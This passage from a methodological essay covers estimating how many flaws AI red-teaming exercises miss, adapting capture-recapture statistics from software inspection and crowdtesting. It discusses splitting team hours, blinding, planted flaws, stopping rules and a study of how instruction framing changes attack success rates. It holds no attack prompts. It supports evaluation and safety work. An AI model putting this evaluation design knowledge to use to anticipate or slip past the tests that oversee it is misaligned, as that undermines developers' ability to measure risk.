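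Small numbers probably explain some of the other underestimates too. The Lincoln-Petersen formula gave no estimate for 27 of the 139 pairs, presumably because they had no defect in common. Leaving those pairs out removes the cases that point to the most undiscovered defects. El Emam and Laitenberger's simulation shows that this effect occurs even when inspectors find defects independently. With 30 equally hard defects and two inspectors who each had an 18 per cent chance of finding each defect, 360 of 1,000 pairs had no defect in common, and the median estimate from the rest was 33 per cent too low.

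#### Are two inspectors enough?

El Emam and Laitenberger reached a more favourable conclusion about pairs, partly because they judged an estimate by whether it led to the right decision about inspecting a document again. In their main test, a document should pass if the inspectors have found at least 57 per cent of its defects, the average for code inspections in a review of published studies. They simulated 1,000 inspections in each of 48 conditions and recommended Chapman's estimate. In 39 conditions, it led to the right decision more often than passing every document would have.

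In El Emam and Laitenberger's study, Chapman's estimate led to the right decision more than 70 per cent of the time in only eight conditions, and in all eight, passing every document would have done at least as well. They call the results "not fully satisfying". Their study mainly shows that a poor estimate can be better than none, and both studies found that pairs often produce estimates that are far too low.

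Correcting the usual underestimate with a factor from past exercises can make some estimates worse. Briand and colleagues multiplied each document's estimate by a factor calculated from the other documents. Estimates that had been far too low stayed too low, while those that had been about right became too high. The correction also increases the variance. If estimates from pairs are typically 45 per cent low, the factor is 1/0.55, or about 1.8, which roughly triples the variance.

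#### Later work on estimators

Later researchers questioned the choice of estimator. *The effect of the number of inspectors on the defect estimates produced* (2008) used data from 73 inspectors and found that estimators based on sample coverage suited inspections better than the jackknife. Sample coverage is the sum of the detection probabilities of the defects found so far, divided by the same sum for all defects, including those not yet found. These estimators estimate it from how often inspectors report the same defect, as Good-Turing estimation does. Saxena reached the same conclusion in a 2012 master's thesis at North Dakota State University, *Investigation of the Effect of the Number of Inspectors on the Software Defect Estimates*, finding that these estimators needed the fewest inspectors to be accurate and precise.

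Walia and Carver (2008), in *The Effect of the Number of Defects on Estimates Produced by Capture-Recapture Models*, found that a document must contain at least 10 to 23 faults, depending on the estimator, for capture-recapture to be usable. The best estimator has varied between data sets, so a red-team organiser should choose one before seeing the results and also report the estimates from the others.

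### Would four red teams be enough?

The number four may not carry over to language models. An inspector can read all of a 27-page document, so a missed defect is usually one that the inspector overlooked. A red team can try only a tiny fraction of possible conversations, so it may miss some flaws because it never tries a conversation that would reveal them. As a result, the flaws probably vary more in how hard they are to find than defects in a document do, which would make the underestimates worse.

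The inspection studies also compared their estimates with a list of defects that people had already noticed. The list leaves out any defects that nobody noticed, so the real underestimates may have been larger than the published ones. Walia and Carver (2008), in *Evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating the abundance of naturally-occurring defects*, argued that researchers needed to test the method on naturally occurring defects before anyone used it in real development. They tested it on two inspections of requirements documents from a university course. Nobody seems to have run a similar test on a language model.

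A red team is usually several people working for days or weeks, so it may be much more likely than a single inspector to find a given flaw. Four inspectors who each find 20 per cent of the flaws would together find 59 per cent if they worked independently. Two teams of four could therefore share more flaws than four people working separately, so the expected overlap is a better guide than the number of teams.

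### Dividing 800 hours

An organiser with a fixed budget has to choose between a few teams that work for a long time and more teams that work for less. Take 800 hours, a model with 100 equally difficult flaws, and testers who each have a 30 per cent chance of finding a given flaw in 200 hours. At a constant finding rate, the chance in 400 hours is 1 − 0.7², or 51 per cent. With *k* independent teams that all have capture probability *p*, the typical error of the estimate is

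1 / √{ N [ (1 − p)^(−k) + k − 1 − k/(1 − p) ] }

which reduces to the earlier formula when there are two teams. The lower half of the table assumes that each team spends its first 40 hours learning how the model and the tools work and finds nothing in that time.

| Design | Capture probability | Distinct flaws found | Found by two or more teams | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, 400 hours each | 0.51 | 76 | 26 | 9.6% |
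| Four teams, 200 hours each | 0.30 | 76 | 35 | 8.3% |
| Two teams, 40 hours of learning each | 0.47 | 72 | 22 | 11.1% |
| Four teams, 40 hours of learning each | 0.25 | 68 | 26 | 11.1% |

Without learning time, both designs find 76 flaws, because an hour of searching is equally productive whoever does it. Four teams give a slightly better estimate because their findings overlap more. Splitting the hours further would help little, since the estimate from eight teams of 100 hours each would have an error of 7.9 per cent. With 40 hours of learning time, four teams find four fewer flaws and their estimate is no more precise.

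Two teams should share the hours about equally. If one team worked 600 hours and the other 200, they would still find 76 flaws, but the error would rise from 9.6 to 11 per cent. A split of 700 and 100 would raise it to 14 per cent.

The table doesn't show that a leak does less harm with four teams than with two. If two of the four exchange findings, the organiser can merge their lists and still have three to compare, whereas a leak between the only two teams can leave no usable estimate. Four teams also form six pairs, and large differences between the pairs' estimates would be a sign of dependence. Smaller differences wouldn't stand out, because each pair would share only about nine flaws, which means an error of 23 per cent.

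The weakest assumption here is that the finding rate is constant. Testers may improve as they learn or slow down as they run out of ideas, and some flaws may take a longer investigation than any 200-hour team would attempt. An organiser with the log of an earlier exercise can replace the assumed rate with the recorded one.

### Bias that more work leaves in place

More testing reliably reduces the error due to chance, but it is a slow and expensive way to reduce bias. Suppose half of the 100 flaws are easy and half are hard, and a team has a 50 per cent chance of finding each easy flaw in 200 hours and a 10 per cent chance of finding each hard one. The team still finds 30 flaws on average.

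| Design | Each team finds | Shared | Estimated total | Error due to chance, by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, 400 hours each | 47 | 30 | 74 | about 5 flaws |
| Two teams, 800 hours each | 64 | 50 | 82 | about 3 flaws |

Doubling the hours halves the stated margin of error, but the organiser would still report 82 flaws, give or take 3, when there are 100. The bias disappears only when the teams have found nearly all the flaws, and by then an estimate is unnecessary.

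Dividing the original 800 hours among four teams does not remove the problem either. An estimator that treats all flaws alike would give 73, and the simplest jackknife would give 84. The jackknife is closer here, but it would have given 107 if all the flaws had been equally difficult. The four lists would hardly help the organiser choose between the two estimators. On average, 27 flaws would appear on one list, 21 on two, 13 on three and 3 on all four. With 73 equally difficult flaws, the figures would be 24, 26, 12 and 2, and differences that small could easily arise by chance.

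In one case simulated by El Emam and Laitenberger, two able inspectors both had a 72 per cent chance of finding each of 10 easy defects and an 8 per cent chance of finding each of 20 hard ones. Estimates of the total number of defects varied little between runs, with the middle half spanning only 13 per cent of the true total, but the median was 53 per cent too low. The inspectors had found about 12 of the 30 defects, well short of the required 57 per cent, and the estimate led to the right decision in only 19 of 1,000 runs.

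Briand and colleagues saw the same pattern in the NASA data when they varied the number of defects. Extreme overestimates became rarer as the number of defects grew, but the median error hardly changed once a document had 12 or more. Once the error due to chance is smaller than the bias an organiser thinks plausible, further searching will still find flaws but will do little to improve the estimate.

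## Which design choices are worth their cost?

An organiser who knows how many hours the budget covers must still decide how many to use for overlap. In the running example, 12 of the 54 findings were rediscoveries. Team B found 24 flaws in 60 hours, or 2.5 hours each, so the 12 that Team A also found took about 30 of the teams' 160 hours. Without that overlap, B could have found at most 12 more flaws that A had not found.

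The real loss from keeping the teams apart is probably smaller, because sharing A's list saves B time only if it helps B decide where not to look. Suppose the model has 60 flaws and B can move all its effort from the 30 that A found to the other 30. Doubling its effort on those raises B's chance of finding each one from 40 to 64 per cent, so it finds 19 new flaws instead of 12. Keeping the teams apart would then lose seven flaws. Often B couldn't redirect all its effort, since nobody knows in advance which conversations will lead to a known flaw. In that case, sharing the list would save little more than the time B spends reporting flaws that A has already found. The loss could also be larger, because some flaws might be found only by working together, and the two lists can't be used to estimate how many.

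### Decisions that an estimate can change

An estimate based on overlap between teams is worthwhile only if some plausible results would lead the developer to act differently, and if the exercise is precise enough to distinguish those results from the others. A developer who will release the model on a fixed date whatever the exercise shows gains nothing from the estimate to make up for the flaws missed in producing it.

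One such decision is whether to test further. If 18 flaws remain and they are as easy to find as the others, another 160 hours from similar teams would find about 13, at about 13 hours per flaw. If 54 remain, the same hours would find about 24, at 7 hours each. A developer willing to spend up to 10 hours per flaw would stop in the first case and continue in the second. But the flaws that both teams missed are probably harder to find than average, so the extra hours would probably find fewer in both cases. The developer could also use the teams' logs to calculate their recent rate of discovery, without estimating the total number of flaws.

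Release is a different decision because it depends on what will still be in the model afterwards. Kaur bases the amount of evidence required on how bad a mistake would be. If releasing an unacceptable model would be 100 times as bad as a needless delay, the developer should release only when the odds that the model is unacceptable are below 1 to 100. Starting from even odds, testing has to cut them by a factor of 100. With the illustrative rates used earlier, each team's failure to break the model cuts the odds by a factor of 9, and these factors multiply only if the teams are separate. Two teams give a factor of 81, which is not quite enough, and three give 729. A third team could therefore change the decision, but it would be unnecessary if a wrong release were only 50 times as bad as a delay.

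Overlap is a poor way to compare two versions of a model. If the old version had 60 flaws and the new one had 45, and the teams kept the same capture probabilities, chance alone would give a typical error of 9 or 10 flaws in the estimate for the old version and about 8 in the estimate for the new one. The estimated difference would then have a typical error of about 12 flaws, compared with a true difference of 15, so the exercise would often miss a reduction of a quarter.

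### When to stop paying for tests

The best measured evidence on the value of overlap estimates comes from crowdtesting, in which companies pay members of the public to test an app and report bugs. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting*, studied 218 tasks that a large Chinese platform completed in two months of 2017. The tasks averaged 213 reports and 26 different bugs each. Managers had largely been guessing when to close tasks.

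The ISENSE tool treats each group of eight successive reports as if it were one team's list and estimates the total number of bugs from the overlap between groups. It closes the task when, for two groups in a row, the estimated total equals the number already found. With this rule, the median task would have found every bug using 30 per cent fewer reports. The platform pays a similar amount for each report, so the cost would have fallen by roughly 30 per cent too. The share of bugs found had a standard deviation of 17 percentage points across tasks. A manager who set the tool to stop at 80 per cent of the bugs would typically have got 89 per cent and saved 53 per cent of the reports.

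In *Crowdtesting* (2018), Wang, Yang and colleagues compared eight stopping rules on the same tasks. Five of them produced these median results.

| Stopping rule | Bugs found | Reports saved |
|---|---|---|
| No new bug in about 20 reports | 91% | 49% |
| Lincoln-Petersen, newest group against all earlier ones | 93% | 48% |
| The estimator in ISENSE, without waiting for a second group | 92% | 41% |
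| Jackknife | 96% | 7% |
| An estimator that allows only for testers of different ability | 50% | 67% |

The simplest rule did as well as Lincoln-Petersen, and its results varied slightly less from task to task. The platform paid about 3,000 yuan per task and ran about 1,000 tasks a year, so the paper estimates a possible saving of 1.47 million yuan a year. On average, that is about 1,470 yuan per task in exchange for missing two or three bugs, which would be worthwhile if the bugs were spelling mistakes but not if one were a leak of payment details.

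Both studies define "all" the bugs as those reported by the end of the task, so an estimate of zero remaining bugs at that point is correct by definition. For much of the second half of a typical task, the jackknife estimate was 3 to 8 per cent above the final count. The studies treat this as error, although the extra bugs may have existed. Using overlap to decide on release also risks stopping too early. When testing stopped at 80 per cent of the total estimated by Lincoln-Petersen, testers had typically found only 65 per cent of the final count. All eight rules also did badly on the 19 of 218 tasks where discoveries dried up and then surged again.

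Crowdtesting managers get overlap without extra effort because their testers duplicate each other's work. Wang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Cutting Away the Confusion From Crowdtesting*, found that 82 per cent of the reports on one platform were duplicates. A red-team organiser has to keep teams apart to get overlap. These results suggest that a record of recent discoveries is enough for deciding when to stop testing.

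### What each choice costs

The table sets out each design choice, using the running example where a figure helps.

| Choice | Error if left out | Effect on the estimated total | Cost | Cheaper partial version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching rule | One flaw counts as two, or two as one | Too high if adjudicators miss matches, too low if the rule is loose | About 27 hours for two adjudicators | One adjudicator, and a second for doubtful pairs |
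| Frozen target | Teams search different sets of flaws | Usually too high | Known flaws stay in the test copy until the slower team finishes | A fixed set of prompts at the start and end, to detect changes |
| Blinding | Findings pass between teams | Too low if teams copy, too high if they avoid each other's ground | Up to 12 flaws, and a coordinator's time | Blind the first part of the exercise, then share |
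| Planned methods | Teams find the same easy flaws, or entirely different ones | Too low in the first case, too high in the second | Some testers work outside their speciality | Teams declare their methods and label each finding |
| Effort records | A short exercise passes for a model with few flaws | Usually too low | A few minutes a day | Hours per person and the time of each finding |
| Attempt log | Subjects that a team never tried count as its misses | Usually too high | Seconds per attempt, and secure storage | A daily list of subjects tried |
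| Random arm | Dependence stays unmeasured | Usually too low | 1,000 test cases, or 500 hours if people run them | Sample only the most serious subject |
| Planted flaws | Capture probabilities stay unmeasured | Usually too low | Engineering time, and testers' time on flaws the developer already knows | Restore a few flaws that the developer has repaired |
| Extra teams | Large chance error, and no check on the first two teams | Either way | A whole team's hours, including time to learn the system | Divide the same hours among more teams |

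The 27 hours for matching assume that each adjudicator spends 15 minutes on each of the 54 reports. Wang, Li and colleagues found that a tester needs almost a working day to sort 500 crowdtesting reports, or about a minute each, but those reports are short and come with screenshots. Their software suggested possible duplicates for each report, and its first five suggestions included 66 to 92 per cent of the true duplicates, depending on the project. An adjudicator could work faster with such a list but shouldn't rely on it alone, because every match it misses raises the estimate.

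Keeping the attempt log takes little time. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), 20 people made 82 attempts in 45-minute sessions, or about one per person every 11 minutes. Spending half a minute on a form for each attempt would add less than 5 per cent to that time. Automated testing can produce the log as a by-product. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes a platform that its developers say records the prompt, reply, score, timing and model for every attack.

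Partial blinding is weak because it leaves too little overlap for a stable estimate. If A and B worked separately for half their hours and then shared everything, they would independently find only about 4 of the same flaws instead of 12. As calculated earlier, one more flaw in common would then lower the estimate from 60 to 48.

#### Choices that cannot wait

Organisers have to make some of these choices before testing starts. Testers cannot unlearn what the other team told them, and nobody can reconstruct failed attempts that went unrecorded. Planted flaws have to be in the model from the beginning, and a team cannot recover time it spent using the wrong method.

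Other choices can wait if the organiser has kept the right material. With full transcripts, adjudicators can judge the outputs again or count flaws by a different unit. With a copy of the tested model, the organiser can draw a random arm after both lists close, or hire a third team if the first two have kept their findings secret. A complete exposure register lets the analyst exclude leaked flaws from the comparison. Even a developer who doesn't currently want estimates should usually keep a model copy and a log, because they make many later repairs possible.

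### Three exercises of rising cost

| Choice | Finding flaws to fix | Comparing two versions | Estimating what remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching rule | Merge repeats | The same rule for both versions | Written rule, two adjudicators |
| Frozen target | No, test the latest version | Freeze both versions | Freeze until the analysis ends |
| Blinding | None | Hide which version is which | Full |
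| Methods | Whatever each tester does best | The same instructions and tools | Crossed between teams |
| Effort records | Time of each finding | Equal attempts at each behaviour | By person and method |
| Attempt log | Whatever software records | Full | Full |
| Random arm | No | The same listed cases on both | Yes, after the lists close |
| Planted flaws | No | No | Restored flaws, if practical |
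| Extra teams | No | No | A third team |

#### Finding flaws to fix

A developer who only wants flaws to repair should let the testers cooperate by sharing a list of known flaws, dividing up the subjects and passing on any attack that works. Merging repeated reports keeps engineers from investigating the same weakness twice. The developer repairs flaws as they are reported, so testing a frozen copy of the system would only slow the work. With 160 hours of testing and one person sorting the reports, the exercise takes about 175 hours.

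Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) describe testing of this type in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*. OpenAI chooses testers to suit its open questions about a model and usually asks them to record the conversation, the kind of risk and its severity in a set format. The findings can be reused after the exercise. After open-ended testing of the image generator DALL-E 3, OpenAI used GPT-4 to turn some of the testers' prompts into larger sets of automated tests. Ahmad and colleagues note that external red teaming takes a lot of time and money. They also warn that results from an early version may be obsolete once the developer adds safeguards, which is another reason not to pay for an estimate at that stage.

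Recording the time of each finding is worth the effort because the organiser can then use a stopping rule, such as ending the exercise after a set number of hours without a new flaw. Before stopping, someone should check the log for subjects nobody has tried and spend a few hours on them, since discoveries may surge again.

#### Comparing two versions

When comparing versions of a model, the developer needs differences in the results to come from the model, so everything else should stay the same. Chouldechova and colleagues compare changing the test between versions to judging one medical treatment by two-year survival and another by three-year survival.

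Instructions are easy to overlook, but they may affect how often attacks succeed. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, rewrote five real sets of instructions into 45 variants and gave them to an AI attacker, which made 22,500 attacks on five open models. Attacks succeeded 21.7 per cent of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4 per cent when they did not. They succeeded 15.1 per cent of the time when the instructions defined the harm and 18.7 per cent when they did not. Changing the risk area typically changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, compared with about 1.31 for changing the model under attack. Whether a variant had examples or definitions depended on which original text it came from, so other features of those texts may explain part of these differences, and human testers may respond differently.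 Still, a developer who adds a careful definition of harm to the instructions for the second version of a model could mistake a resulting drop in successful attacks for an improvement in the model.

The organiser gives all testers the same instructions, randomly assigns each tester to one of the two versions, which are given false names, and has them make the same number of attempts at each listed behaviour. The organiser then has every flaw found in one version tried on the other, because testers may have missed it there. The same judge applies the same rule to both versions. With 160 hours of testing per version and 15 minutes to sort each report, this takes about 350 hours.

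Running the same list of cases on both versions adds a comparison that doesn't depend on where testers chose to look, but it detects only large differences unless the list is long. Kaur calculates that a test needs about 3,700 prompts per version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent. Keeping testers from seeing each other's findings would add little, because the developer isn't estimating a total.

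#### Estimating what remains

The third exercise includes nearly everything, because each omission leaves an error, listed in the table of costs, that more hours won't remove. The third team also provides a backup if information leaks between the other two. Three teams that each spend 200 hours and find 30 flaws would need 600 hours of testing and 45 hours of matching, not counting the random arm and the planted flaws.

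If the organiser can include only one of those two, the choice depends on which flaws matter most. A random arm suits failures that a short standard test can trigger. Planted flaws suit failures that appear only after long investigation, provided the developer can restore old flaws without changing much else. Planted flaws also take up testers' time. In the earlier example, A and B made 18 finds of planted flaws between them, all of which the developer already knew about.

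### The case for letting teams cooperate

Experienced testers may object that this third exercise wastes the time of the testers who are hardest to find. Ahmad and colleagues expect that judging the outputs of more capable models will take more expertise, and some subjects may have only a handful of qualified testers. Splitting them into separate teams prevents them from building on each other's ideas. It also exposes more of them to disturbing material to find the same 12 flaws. If the developer spent the money for matching, planting and sampling on more joint testing instead, the model would probably have fewer flaws at release.

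A cooperative exercise produces a list of flaws but little evidence about how many it missed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cautions that a red team's failure to identify risks does not mean the risks are low, particularly if the team had limited access or resources. A developer still choosing between release and delay needs better evidence, which separate teams can provide. A joint session after both teams close their lists can recover some of the findings they missed by working apart.

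Keeping teams separate isn't worth the cost in several common situations. Early in development, a model has obvious flaws to repair, and an estimate of how many more are hidden won't change anyone's plans. If only one competent team exists for a subject, dividing it produces two weak teams and a tiny overlap. Separation is also a poor choice when the planning formula predicts only three or four shared flaws, because chance would dominate the estimate. If the developer has already decided to release the model, the money is better spent on finding flaws. Separation makes most sense for a final candidate, when the release decision is still open and there is time to act on the estimate.

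### Fixing the analysis in advance

The crowdtesting comparison also shows why the organiser should choose the analysis before seeing the data. Rules applied to the same 218 tasks found anywhere from 50 to 96 per cent of the bugs in the median task. Someone free to pick a rule afterwards could have defended closing a task early or keeping it open. Kaur recommends that developers register the kinds of harm, the failure rate they want to detect, the sampling method and the decision criteria beforehand. For an overlap exercise, the plan should settle:

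- the decision at stake, and which results would lead to which action;
- the kinds of flaw in scope, the unit for counting them, the validity test and the tie-break for disputed matches;
- the main estimator, the others to report beside it, and what to report if the overlap is zero;
- the range of odds ratios to consider, with a reason for each end and a rule for revising it in the light of planted flaws or a random arm;
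- how to treat leaked, repaired and unresolved findings;
- the hours after which each team stops, so that nobody ends the exercise when the estimate happens to look good.

Reports also need the raw counts and the instructions. Kaur reviewed nine public documents on leading models and found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. Where publishing the instructions would help attackers, Feffer, Qian and colleagues suggest describing their features instead, such as length, subject and whether they contain examples. A full statement for teams A and B could read as follows.

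> Teams A and B tested the same frozen copy of the model, with its system prompt and filters, for the kinds of flaw listed in the attached rules. Both received the attached instructions. Team A made 2,000 attempts by hand in 100 hours, and Team B made 40,000 by automated search in 60 hours. A reported 30 valid flaws and B reported 24, with 12 in common, so 42 are known. No findings are unresolved. Two adjudicators, who did not know which team wrote which report, agreed on 8 matches and disputed another 8 (kappa 0.66). A third adjudicator accepted 4 of those. Accepting none would raise the estimated total from 60 to 90, and accepting all 8 would lower it to 45. The exposure register has no entries. Both teams had read the same public write-ups, and published techniques expose 9 of the 12 shared flaws. Separate estimates for flaws that published techniques expose and for the rest add up to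 80. The teams missed about 18 flaws if they were independent, or about 54 if their odds ratio was 3, the highest value in the plan. Allowing for chance as well, they could have missed as few as 5 or as many as about 150. These figures cover only flaws of the listed kinds that teams working in these ways could find, and they do not measure how serious the missed flaws are.
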